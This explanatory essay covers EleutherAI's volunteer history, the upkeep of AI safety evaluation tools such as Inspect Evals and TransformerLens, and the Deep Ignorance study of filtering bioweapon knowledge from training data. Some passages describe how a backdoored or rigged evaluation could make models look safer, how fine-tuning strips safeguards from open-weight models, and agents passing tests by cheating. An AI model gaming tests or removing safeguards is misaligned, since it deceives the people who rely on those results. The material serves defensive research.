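Phang and his co-authors were members themselves, as were the people who wrote most of the group's history. Their accounts can show how a volunteer project gets into trouble and that this one recovered, but not how often either happens. We hear little from people who drifted away, and we can't calculate a retention rate because EleutherAI had no formal membership in those years. Anyone could join the server, and many people talked there for months without working on a project.

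### A chat server and borrowed chips

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. According to EleutherAI, the group was for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had just announced. Leahy still had access to some of Google's AI chips from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the members didn't expect to get very far but had nothing better to do during the pandemic.

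EleutherAI's members got further than they expected. By New Year's Day 2021 they had published the Pile, a large collection of training text. They also trained two models called GPT-Neo but did not release them for several months. The code had many problems, and the members saw the models as practice for something bigger. After their release in March 2021, the models were downloaded more than 100,000 times.

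While training its next big model, GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI wanted to keep a copy from every stage, but the disk was too small, so someone had to keep moving old copies elsewhere by hand. EleutherAI later admitted that the team forgot to do this more than once, and the run crashed. A salaried team might have forgotten too. The volunteers finished the model, and in February 2022 it was the largest freely available language model in the world.

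### How alignment grew from one channel

EleutherAI has given two accounts of how central alignment was in its early years. In 2021 it wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation". In May 2023, its leaders recalled in *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* that many core members had thought alignment was important, but that it was "not the primary focus". Both may be true, since people can worry about AI and still spend their time on training code. The second account is more useful here because it describes what people did.

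EleutherAI's alignment work began mostly as discussion in a single channel, which grew into several channels and reading groups. One group invited researchers to present their interpretability papers, and another followed a modified version of a beginners' course by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Some members won prizes in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. These activities needed little money or hardware.

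The talk did change what some people worked on. Shivanshu Purohit, who joined because OpenAI had not given him access to GPT-3, wrote in 2021 that the server had made him focus on AI safety for the first time. Two years later he was one of the three people running EleutherAI.

Research output is harder to interpret. In its second retrospective, published in early 2023, EleutherAI counted 28 papers and 10 codebases by its members over the previous 18 months. That is a lot for a group with no employer, but none of the five papers it highlighted was mainly about alignment. They covered a language model, an image generator, training on many tasks at once, the group's own way of working, and predicting protein structures. BigScience led one of them, and EleutherAI had only a minor part in another, which included helping with interpretability. In 2022, Phang and colleagues still described the group's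 interpretability research as unpublished.

EleutherAI released the models partly to help alignment researchers elsewhere, and they may have done so. But when it offered copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved partway through training, which would have let outsiders study how the model developed, it received no serious requests for them.

A count of papers is also a poor measure of whether a community is active, because papers come out long after the work. Members built the image generator in the spring of 2021 and wrote it up about a year later, after the server had gone quiet.

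### The lull of April to July 2022

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, activity fell so far that members "sometimes wondered if EleutherAI was over". EleutherAI attributes this mainly to its leaders turning to other work. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an alignment company. Gao and another prominent member, Ben Wang, joined OpenAI. Stability AI, which makes image generators, hired most of the people experienced with text-to-image models. Others remained but spent their time on projects run by other groups, such as BigScience.

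The departures then caused more departures, because people had come to the server partly to be near the researchers. When the research moved, they followed it, and everyone else had less reason to stay.

A few resignations can empty a project. Suppose 20 people are active. Six are committed and will stay however many others leave. Another six will stay only while at least 10 people are active, and the remaining eight only while at least 16 are. If a company hires four of the committed members, 16 people are left and nobody else leaves. If it hires five, 15 are left, so the eight leave. That leaves seven people, so the six who need at least 10 leave too, and only one person remains.

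| What happens | Change | People active |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 |
| A company hires five committed members | −5 | 15 |
| Eight leave because there are fewer than 16 | −8 | 7 |
| Six leave because there are fewer than ten | −6 | 1 |
| An organiser brings in nine people at once | +9 | 10 |
| The six return | +6 | 16 |
| The eight return | +8 | 24 |

None of the fourteen who followed the first five had a complaint about the project or a better offer. This makes it hard to tell from the outside whether a quiet project has failed or whether people left only because others did. The example also suggests that recruiting people one at a time won't help much after a collapse, since each newcomer finds no one else active, but that nine people who arrive together can restart the project.

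Real people don't have fixed thresholds, of course, and some of EleutherAI's members must have left for reasons of their own.

### Dull work and valuable skills

Two of EleutherAI's leaders explained the trouble differently. Leahy thought you can't get people to do boring things they don't want to do unless you pay them. Stella Biderman, who was not a founder but became its leader, thought the group was too chaotic to keep talented people. It was in effect teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to use them for free.

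There is evidence for both explanations. The forgotten disk and the models left in storage fit Leahy's. So does the experience of Phang and colleagues, who found that volunteers were often keen on a project at first, then gradually did less and delivered work late or not at all. The hiring by OpenAI and Stability AI fits Biderman's explanation.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If volunteers leave because the work is dull, a paid core team could do it. That would do little about the problem Biderman describes, which affects people who enjoy the work and are good at it. Her problem also gets worse as the project succeeds, because the better it trains people, the more companies want to hire them. A nonprofit is unlikely to match what companies pay, so it has to offer something else. Biderman herself turned down offers from companies that build language models because she wanted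 to keep working on open-source AI.

Neither explanation accounts for Leahy's own departure. He left to work on alignment full time in a more structured organisation, and his view of volunteers is also a good argument for founding a company.

When EleutherAI set out its approach to alignment in 2023, its first criterion for a new project was that its volunteers, partners and collaborators be enthusiastic about it. This is sensible for a group that can't order anyone to work, but it doesn't help keep existing projects maintained.

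### Paying people to come back

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning how to restart EleutherAI, focusing on getting people to do research in the server again. She opened a channel for her own project, Pythia, and persuaded two well-known members, Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, to run theirs in public too. She also helped current and former contributors find funding so that EleutherAI could be their part-time job. Much of the support came from Stability AI, which had hired away many of the image researchers a few months earlier.

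This worked, but slowly. In December 2022, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of language models that lets researchers study how a model changes as it trains. Within a week, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written in about it. The partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B had offered something similar, but nobody had wanted them, so designing Pythia for this purpose seems to have mattered.

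The server also helped revive a stalled project. Biderman and two others had begun work on the Tuned Lens, a tool for examining how a language model's prediction forms from layer to layer, but the work stopped because one of them started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose, who had joined the server after a friend told her about an interpretability channel, picked it up and extended it. Before long, nearly a dozen people were writing interpretability papers. As supporters of open development would hope, a stranger could continue the Tuned Lens because the work was in the open, though it had sat idle for some time first.

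By early 2023, EleutherAI had concluded that most contributors could not do advanced AI research on top of a forty-hour job. It became a nonprofit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began doing research full time. Its funders included Stability AI, Hugging Face, two cloud-computing firms and the design company Canva, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*.

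Too much changed at once to attribute EleutherAI's revival to salaries alone. Biderman brought new projects and a plan as well as money, and interest in open language models was growing quickly. Other groups were also releasing large models by then, which freed EleutherAI to study models more and train fewer of them. The revival also began months before the nonprofit existed, though it included paid part-time work from early on.

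Volunteers created EleutherAI, but its paid staff probably outnumber its regular volunteers. In late 2026 it had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It now asks people who come to learn about AI research mainly to watch. There is little distinction between employees and others on its server, but staff have the final say over the main software libraries. Its safety work covers safeguards for open-weight models and problems such as deception and flattery, and includes the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtered training data.

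### What became of Minetest and Conjecture

Some of EleutherAI's work did not survive the change. Its largest alignment project outside language models was built on Minetest, a free game similar to Minecraft, and was meant to study agents that tamper with their own reward instead of doing their task. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* adds a second aim, corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets its operators correct it or shut it down.

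In July 2023 five contributors reported that they had adapted the game so that researchers could train agents in it, and had trained one to chop wood. Simple training failed because the agent flailed about and hardly ever hit a tree, so the team made it dig constantly, took away most of its other movements and rewarded it for getting close to trees. EleutherAI reported that the team then looked inside the network and found a unit that responded to trees, but could not work out the whole mechanism.

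That was still a long way from reward tampering. The team planned to update the software, record human players and build agents that plan ahead, and it asked for more volunteers. What happened next is unclear. In July 2026 EleutherAI's *Alignment* page still listed Minetest as a current project, but later that year the institute left it out of its summary of its safety work. The project seems to have gradually stopped without an announcement.

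This example may be weak evidence against volunteer work, because the report came out after EleutherAI had become a nonprofit, and its first author, Curtis Huebner, was the institute's head of alignment. By October 2024 Huebner was writing on EleutherAI's blog about how outsiders could find risks in training data. Agents built on language models had also become much better by then, so dropping a wood-chopping agent may have been a good decision. A short note explaining this would have helped anyone thinking of joining the project.

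Conjecture had investors, salaries and managers, which EleutherAI had lacked. It began in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, according to Conjecture (2022), and grew to 18 full-time staff within about a year. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

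The server that Leahy had found too disorganised for serious work has outlasted the company he founded to do that work. One company's closure and one bad summer for volunteers are both weak evidence about how such groups fare in general. But the closure does show that paying people to do dull work won't keep an organisation going if its plan fails or its money runs out.

### The Summer of Open AI Research

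A more recent experiment, the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), comes closer to measuring whether volunteers stay. EleutherAI ran it in August 2025, with beginners joining projects led by researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and elsewhere. The idea came up in the off-topic channel of EleutherAI's server, and the organisers had little time and no budget.

The organizers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 people were still active, 70% of those who started. EleutherAI called this "surprisingly decent" and expected a lower figure the next year.

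Some of the 43 people who dropped out may have had no project left to work on. If the two projects that stopped were of average size, they had about 24 members between them. Unless those people moved to other projects, about 118 were left in the ten that continued, and roughly 84% of them stayed to the end. SOAR would then have lost more participants because projects stopped than because individuals lost interest. Either way, there seems to be no shortage of people willing to help, but there is probably a shortage of good supervision, since each project had about twelve beginners.

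The 70% is weak evidence about alignment work, though, because most of the listed results were on other topics. At least four papers from SOAR had reached academic workshops by the time of EleutherAI's retrospective.

| Subject of the paper | Listed authors | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a piece of piano music | 9 | No |
| Compressing audio for language models | 6 | No |
| Reducing a language model's invented answers | 2 | Yes, a safeguard |
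| How models that process images misjudge space | 10 | Not mainly |

Only two of the 27 authors worked on the safeguard. More papers were under review, and some projects produced software or a website, so safety may have made up a larger share of the work than of these publications. But a programme can keep most of its volunteers and still do little for alignment if they are free to choose unrelated projects, such as piano music.

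Finishing a summer project also doesn't mean staying in the field. The obvious comparison for SOAR is MATS, a funded programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Completion rates would be a poor way to compare them, because a stipend gives people a reason to finish even if they plan to do something else afterwards. A better measure would be how many people from each programme were doing safety research two years later, and how many of them would have done it anyway. It is too early to know this for SOAR, and EleutherAI offers testimonials instead. One participant, a physicist, became a MATS fellow soon afterwards and thought SOAR had made the difference to how the application looked. In that case the free programme was a first step towards the funded one, so the two programmes aren't necessarily rivals.

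### Where the trained people went

That participant also suggests a kinder view of the 2022 departures. If a volunteer group trains people who then do alignment research elsewhere, it may have succeeded even if none of them comes back. When Leahy left, he wrote that EleutherAI had given him the skills and friendships he needed for his next steps.

The people whose moves EleutherAI described went to quite different kinds of work.

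| Who | Where they went | Work there | Alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black | Conjecture | Alignment research, including interpretability | Yes |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Gao's own alignment research | Yes |
| Louis Castricato | CarperAI | Free software for training models on human feedback | Partly |
| Ben Wang | OpenAI | Language-model research | Apparently not |
| Most text-to-image researchers | Stability AI | Image generators | No |
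| Tanishq Abraham | MedARC | Medical uses of AI | No |

The kinder view fits the three founders best, because they all went on to alignment research. It fits the image researchers worst, and they were probably the largest group. Castricato is in between, because training on human feedback can make a model behave better and also makes it a better product. It is also unclear whether he left, since Phang and colleagues described CarperAI as a lab within EleutherAI, while the second retrospective listed it among the groups that had become independent.

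We also don't know how much of the alignment research EleutherAI was responsible for. Purohit credits the Discord server with his interest in safety, but someone who already wanted to work on alignment might have found a job in it without spending two years there.

Moving to a company can also take work out of public view. At EleutherAI, strangers could read the discussion, including the failures, which is how Belrose was able to take over the Tuned Lens. Conjecture had a policy of restricting information it considered dangerous, which may have been wise but prevents outsiders from building on the restricted research.

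People also moved in the other direction. Biderman met Hailey Schoelkopf and Colin Raffel through BigScience, and both became prominent contributors to EleutherAI. Gao kept joining EleutherAI's alignment discussions after moving to OpenAI. This circulation is probably healthy for the field as a whole, but it is less helpful to people who depend on what the departed members made. Alignment research may have gained from Gao's move, but Gao is the first-named author of EleutherAI's evaluation library, and its users still needed somebody to fix its bugs.

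## Whether community-built safety tools can be kept reliable

Users of a shared safety test depend on someone to repair it, often long after its authors have stopped working on it. Repair work on Inspect Evals, a library of evaluations that government institutes use, has been organised in several ways. UK AISI launched the library in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that coordinates volunteer engineers, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre.

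Researchers often publish a test as a paper with code that is hard for others to run. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that many organisations had kept their own versions of these tests private, which led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. With a shared library, somebody could rewrite each test once in a common format for everyone to use.

The library includes safety tests such as AgentHarm and Cybench, which tests how well agents attack computer systems, and many general tests of coding, mathematics and knowledge. Safety researchers use the general tests too, for example to check that they have set up a new model correctly before they look for dangerous abilities.

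### How volunteers added a test

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the repository's first eight months from the maintainers' perspective. The maintainers organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, with one manager for every 5 to 10 engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan for what the test covered, how to score it and how to check the new version. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before anyone wrote code. People outside the cohorts could also take on a test by themselves, and the maintainers answered their questions and reviewed their code.

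Volunteers in a cohort worked in pairs and ran each other's versions on part of the data. Automated tests checked the code, and people read the records of test runs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. These checks matter for safety tests because a broken tool for opening files would make an agent fail every task that involves a file, so a model with dangerous skills would look harmless.

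As a last check, volunteers ran a leading model on the new version, and its score had to match the published one within 5%. Mismatches were fairly common because papers often left out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A volunteer whose score didn't match had to work out whether the new code was faulty or the paper was incomplete.

Running a whole test can be expensive. Abbas and colleagues asked for the full dataset where feasible, but volunteers often used a random sample limited to $100 of computing or 10–20% of the questions.

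### What 100 questions can confirm

Suppose a paper reports that a model answered 60% of a test's questions correctly, and a volunteer checks a new version of the test by running the model on 100 randomly chosen questions. Even if the new version works exactly like the original, the score may differ because the sample happens to be easier or harder. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies from one sample to another, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or almost 10 points either way.

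A sample score of 60% is therefore compatible with a true score from about 50% to 70%, so it can't by itself confirm a match within 5%. If the 5% is relative to the original score, the match must be within three points, which is even harder to confirm. The margin of error shrinks slightly because the test has a limited number of questions. If the 100 sampled questions are a tenth of the whole test, the margin falls from about 10 points to about 9.

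In the next table, a result counts as a match if it is within five points of the published 60%, which is assumed to be exact. The last column is for a faulty version whose true score is 52%.

| Questions in the sample | 95% margin | Chance that a correct version passes | Chance that the faulty version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 51% | 40% |
| 100 | 10 points | 74% | 30% |
| 400 | 5 points | 96% | 12% |
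| 1,000 | 3 points | Over 99% | 3% |

With 100 questions, about a quarter of correct versions fail, so somebody has to search for a fault that does not exist. The faulty version passes nearly a third of the time.

Ten questions are enough to reveal a gross fault, such as a test that crashes or marks everything wrong. Small samples are much worse at catching rare faults, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If three out of 500 questions are faulty, a 15% sample will miss all three about 61% of the time.

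Comparing the two versions question by question narrows the margin of error. Suppose the volunteer can also run the original code on the same model and the same 100 questions. Both versions mark 58 answers right and 38 wrong, and they disagree on four, two in each direction, so each scores 60%. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a combined standard error of √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points, and a margin of about 14 points on the difference between them. But the versions agree on 96 questions, and the paired calculation uses only the spread of the question-by-question differences. Its standard error is 2 points and its margin is about 4, which is small enough to confirm a match within five points.

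Pairing works because a hard question is hard for both versions, so chance variation in which questions were sampled mostly cancels out. The volunteer can also see which four answers to read. Abbas and colleagues use pairing to compare two models on the same test, but the arithmetic is the same for two versions of a test. However, the volunteer needs the original's result for each question, so a paper that publishes only an average doesn't help unless its code still runs.

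Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Abbas and colleagues measure this by running 100 questions ten times each. In the invented example, each question's variance is 0.24. Suppose 0.10 of that comes from the model's randomness and 0.14 from some questions being harder than others. Averaging ten runs cuts the part due to randomness from 0.10 to 0.01, and the margin of error on the score falls from 9.6 points to 7.6. More runs could not bring it below 7.3, so the volunteer would do better to add questions.

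Using paired comparisons and averaging repeated runs can together reduce noise considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison, or 1 to 2 points if researchers also average repeated runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors and paired differences alongside scores, which would let readers see when a gap between two models is too small to be meaningful.

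Later instructions in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file for AI coding agents, set a tighter budget. Each new test needed a report on models from at least two providers, using the whole dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever was cheaper. If $5 bought fewer than 20 questions, the agent had to warn the contributor that the sample was too small. Twenty questions may be enough to show whether a test runs, but they provide almost no evidence of whether its scores are right.

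### Three posts sought and 1.2 funded

By September 2025 the library had more than 90 evaluations, and UK AISI was paying Arcadia Impact to manage it. The team had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts and asked for 3, but got 1.2 for the next three months. The institute's budget was tight, and the contract now had to cover value-added tax. The team described the shortage in an appeal on Manifund, a fundraising website for research and other projects.

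The team had promised to answer bug reports and pull requests within three days. It estimated that doing so more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, and it expected to have fewer than 45. New volunteers would not have solved this, since much of the growing workload was reviewing what volunteers sent in.

Six people at UK AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI, sent detailed feedback that September. Some did not trust the library's versions of tests and were already running their own quality checks, which the team admitted was wasted and duplicated effort. They had encountered tests that crashed and, more worryingly, tests that seemed to work while a badly configured tool made the result invalid. Some evaluations also stopped working entirely when Hugging Face released a new version of one of its packages.

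The library was supposed to end this duplication, and it may still have reduced it, because checking a shared version is less work than writing one. UK AISI staff also said the library let them run far more tests, and that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. But the team had asked for these endorsements to support its appeal, so the complaints are probably better evidence.

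The appeal raised the $50,000 that the team wanted, enough to fund about three positions for three months. Two donors, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. It is odd that tests used by two governments depended on small donations for even one quarter, but the public-good argument would lead us to expect it.

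### The change of 8 May 2026

Keeping all the evaluations in one package caused another difficulty, which more money would not have removed. Suppose one evaluation needs version 3 of a piece of software and another needs version 4. A user who installs both evaluations in the usual way can have only one version, so one evaluation may break or, worse, give slightly different scores. Each new evaluation makes such a conflict more likely.

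By 2026 Inspect Evals had more than 120 evaluations, and its maintainers decided that keeping up their quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable", according to the library's *About the Register*. They also thought that fully checking the quality of every submission discouraged contributors and would not work for a growing collection. Since 8 May 2026, authors have had to keep new evaluations in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. The older ones remain in the package.

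| | Evaluations in the package | New evaluations in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code is | Inspect Evals' repository | The author's repository |
| Supporting software | One set of versions for all | A separate installation for each |
| Main checks before acceptance | A long checklist, test results and human code review | Automated checks and an AI review of the code |
| Who repairs the code | Inspect Evals' maintainers and approved contributors | The author |

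The new checks are much lighter. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* sets out the old requirements, which included a report on whether the test measured what its name suggested and an analysis of why models had passed or failed. Authors can now treat these requirements as advice. Inspect Evals' guide to the register requires a public repository, a few standard files and the exact version of the code that the listing refers to. Anthropic's Claude then reads the code to check that the described test exists, looks runnable and is free of obvious malicious behaviour such as stealing passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude.

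The rules for labelling changes have also become optional for authors in the register. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains that evaluations in the package have labels such as 2-A. The number goes up when a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users may have to alter their commands. The new number helps people avoid mistaking a corrected scoring rule for progress by the model.

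The maintainers have also restricted who can change the older evaluations. After the May change, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still allowed anyone to submit bug fixes. By 25 September 2026, the project accepted pull requests only from pre-approved contributors, according to the notes for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). The same rule appears in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), from November. Neither release gives a reason. Others can still report a fault and upload a record of the test run that demonstrates it. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library.

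Outsiders can therefore still find faults, but a smaller group repairs them. This fits the earlier argument that open communities are better at finding problems than at maintaining tools. The arrangement may also exclude some very productive people. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, one contributor with a grant reports working for seven months and getting 56 pull requests accepted across the Inspect projects, 25 of them in Inspect Evals. Someone like that could presumably get approval now, but a newcomer has fewer ways to earn it.

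### Whether the register cures fragmentation

The register allows the code to be fragmented, but every listed test must use Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the group, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had found it "quite painful" to adapt its evaluations to whatever software each partner used. A shared format removes much of that work, even if the people who wrote two tests have never spoken.

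Separate repositories also limit the damage from a mistake. Abbas and colleagues warned in 2025 that a central library could become a single point of failure, where an error in one test could spread to the research of everyone who used the library. If each author keeps their test in its own repository, a faulty update to one can't break the others.

The register does much less about duplicated work. UK AISI's *Evals*, the institute's list of tests for Inspect, includes two versions of several coding tests. One comes from Inspect Evals and the other from Inspect Harbor, a package by Meridian Labs, which also develops Petri. For example, both include Frontier-CS, a set of computer science problems. The Inspect Evals version has 238 problems (172 algorithmic and 66 research), while the Harbor version has only 172, all algorithmic. A model that solved half of the algorithmic problems and a fifth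 of the research ones would score about 42% on the first version and 50% on the second. Someone comparing two companies' "Frontier-CS scores" might not notice that they came from different tests.

Some of the duplication is useful. Inspect Harbor has two versions of SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to solve real software problems. Both have the same name and the same 731 problems, but the second hides the code's later history and blocks access to GitHub so that agents can't look up the answers. Its author seems to have fixed a weakness in the test. An organisation that insisted on one official version might have made this fix harder, or might have ensured that everyone got it.

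The most serious drawback is that nobody has to keep a listed test correct. Each listing points to one fixed version of the code, so users can repeat an old experiment exactly. But if the author fixes a fault, users who follow the listing still get the faulty version until somebody updates the listing. An author who loses interest may never fix the fault. Inspect Evals plans to publish more information about each test's quality and may introduce minimum standards. Until then, a government institute that wants to rely on a new test has to check more than it did before, and several institutes may each repeat the same checks.

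A shared record of trusted results, which Abbas and colleagues proposed before the change, would help with this, though someone would have to maintain it. If one institute had already run a listed test on a whole dataset and published its method and results, others could examine those results without paying to rerun the test.

### TransformerLens and its three maintainers

TransformerLens is a smaller project that interpretability researchers use to record and alter a language model's internal state as it runs. More than 500 public code repositories depended on it by 2025, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research, according to a comment on the project's Manifund page.

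Nanda created TransformerLens but had stopped running it by the time Bryce Meyer took over part-time in April 2024. According to Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer and other contributors dealt with every pending pull request in the first month and merged about 30. Around 20 people had written them, but many had waited a long time because the project lacked someone to accept or reject them.

In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 to cover two months' work, or $30,000 to keep going until the end of the year. Nanda paid for the two months, and later funding covered full-time development for the rest of 2025. In February 2026 Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer before, became the main maintainer. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that Meyer needed to step back but doesn't say why, so it would be wrong to assume the short grants were the cause.

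The project survived both changes of maintainer, and version 3.0 came out in April 2026. But each time, the successor came through personal contacts. The researcher Joseph Bloom had asked Meyer during a conversation, and Meyer introduced Larson to the library. Nanda also helped fund both this project and Inspect Evals, which suggests that quite a small group of people keeps such tools going.

Version 3.0 also reduced maintenance. In older versions, a volunteer had to rebuild each new type of model inside the library, and any difference from the original could produce a false result. The new version keeps the original model and adds a thin layer, called an adapter, through which researchers can observe it. It supports 48 types of model, compared with about two dozen families in version 2.0.

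Checking an adapter is also easier than checking an evaluation. The project's software gives the same input to the original and adapted models and compares their outputs. These should be practically identical, so one clear mismatch reveals a fault, without the need for 400 questions to rule out chance. A volunteer the maintainer has never met can therefore submit an adapter with good evidence that it works.

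Even so, an update can surprise users. TransformerLens used to simplify a model's weights automatically when it loaded them, but version 3.0 does so only if the user asks. A researcher who repeats an old analysis in the new system without reading the instructions may get different numbers from the same model.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Two failures in ordinary open-source software explain why people worry about widely used tools with very few maintainers. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. A contributor had left out a check on the length of a message, and the reviewer missed it. For two years, attackers could have read passwords and secret keys from the memory of affected servers. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, which had about one full-time developer.

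Heartbleed was an honest mistake and a good argument for more reviewers, but the backdoor in xz, a file compression program, was deliberate. A person or group using the name Jia Tan offered to help and contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts pressed the tired, unpaid maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then hid malicious code in xz that could have let an attacker into many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long.

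A safety test would be a tempting target for the same method, because people often run tests on computers that hold the passwords to their AI accounts. An attacker could also change the scoring slightly so that one company's models looked safer. The register's fixed versions help, since a later malicious change would not reach users automatically. But its AI review might miss a careful attack. Jia Tan hid much of the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and a library of evaluations contains a lot of test data.

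Choosing successors from people the current maintainers already know, as TransformerLens has done, makes this kind of attack harder, but it also rules out most of the people who might do the job well.

### AI-written contributions and AI-run checks

Maintainers now have to review code that took almost no time to produce. Archestra, an AI software company with an open-source product, received 27 pull requests for a single request to support another company's models. According to Archestra's *only responsible ai*, most of the contributors had not tried to test their code, and one employee spent half a day every week clearing out AI-generated material. Archestra paid rewards for some contributions, which probably attracted more.

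Security reports have the same problem. Alexander (2026), who helps maintain an open-source project, writes that all the reports it had recently received were obviously AI-generated. People who find security flaws traditionally get public credit, and Alexander wonders whether the senders want the flaws fixed or only want the credit. The project has sometimes declined to issue a public notice for minor flaws because coordinating a private repair and a release takes so much effort. AI-generated reports can still describe real flaws, so the maintainers can't discard them all.

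These are individual complaints, and neither project makes safety tools. Some broader evidence suggests that maintainers are responding to the problem. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found that 118 had rules about AI use by contributors. Of those, 78% allowed AI help and 22% discouraged it. About half required disclosure, and 74% required a human to take part, usually by reviewing and understanding the code. These counts don't show how much extra work AI has caused or whether the rules reduce it.

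Inspect Evals' guide recommends coding agents, but it requires a person to review and test the agents' code before submitting it and to write any replies to the human maintainers. The project later restricted pull requests, but it hasn't said that AI-written code was the reason.

Restrictions of this kind can turn away people who would have become maintainers, and the project has no way of knowing who they were. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) discusses letting maintainers require an approved topic before anyone can open a pull request, and warns that such limits can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most. When contributors to Django, a tool for building websites, considered a similar limit in *Limiting PR creation to “verified” contributors/collaborators*, one was concerned about people who send in small, helpful changes without registering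 an issue first.

AI may also take over some of the reviewing. When someone changed an evaluation in the Inspect Evals package, Claude compared the new code with the project's written standards and posted a list of problems. Another AI tool searched records of test runs for failures unrelated to a model's ability, such as a lost network connection, and for successes that came from cheating. Jay Bailey, the package's technical lead, wrote that AI workflows had taken up most of one quarter. At TransformerLens, Larson is building a Claude tool that would write the first draft of a new adapter.

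Inspect Evals acknowledges that its automated checks have limits. Its AI review only reads the code, so it can't determine whether an evaluation works, and a human still had to approve each change. The tool for sorting test records is faster than a person but may miss subtle problems. Apparently no one has published how much time any of these checks saves, so it is unclear whether they make up for the work created by extra submissions. If contributors write their code with Claude and Claude then reviews it, Claude may also overlook mistakes it helped make.

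AI help seems safest where maintainers have an easy, independent way to check the result. They can check Larson's adapters against the original model, which supplies the right answer whoever wrote the code. For an evaluation, they usually have only a published score to compare with. A faulty version with a true score of 52% has a 30% chance of passing a check on 100 questions, whether an AI agent or a careless volunteer wrote it.

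## How outside researchers and company safety teams compare

Outside researchers and company safety teams differ in what they discover, what they can access, how easily others can check their findings, and how long their teams last. In one study of training data, for example, outsiders did work that others had mostly left to companies.

### What Deep Ignorance found

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model could provide little dangerous information even if it never refused.

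Their filter first searched about 410 million documents for 6,178 technical terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the rest. It would keep a notice telling people to cover their coughs, for example, but remove a description of how to create a pathogen.

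The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one of them on unfiltered text. It compared what they knew using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. A model can score well above chance on these questions without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores about 25%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all got right from the answer options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

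In the table below, the strong filter removed everything the keyword search flagged. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but used both stages for the last part.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Risky biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% | 25% |

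Filtering removed almost all of the model's advantage over guessing when the options were hidden, but only about half when they were shown. With the options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the model with the weak filter scored 9 points above. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge.

The team then tried to undo the protection by training the finished models on the kind of paper the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), the filtered models had learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model. The best existing safeguard, which developers add after the main training, failed quickly, and even further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it.

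This attack takes about 17 hours on two chips, so the price of computing would stop almost no one. Finding the right text may be harder. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of expert material to be the main obstacle for an attacker, though they don't know how much an attacker would need.

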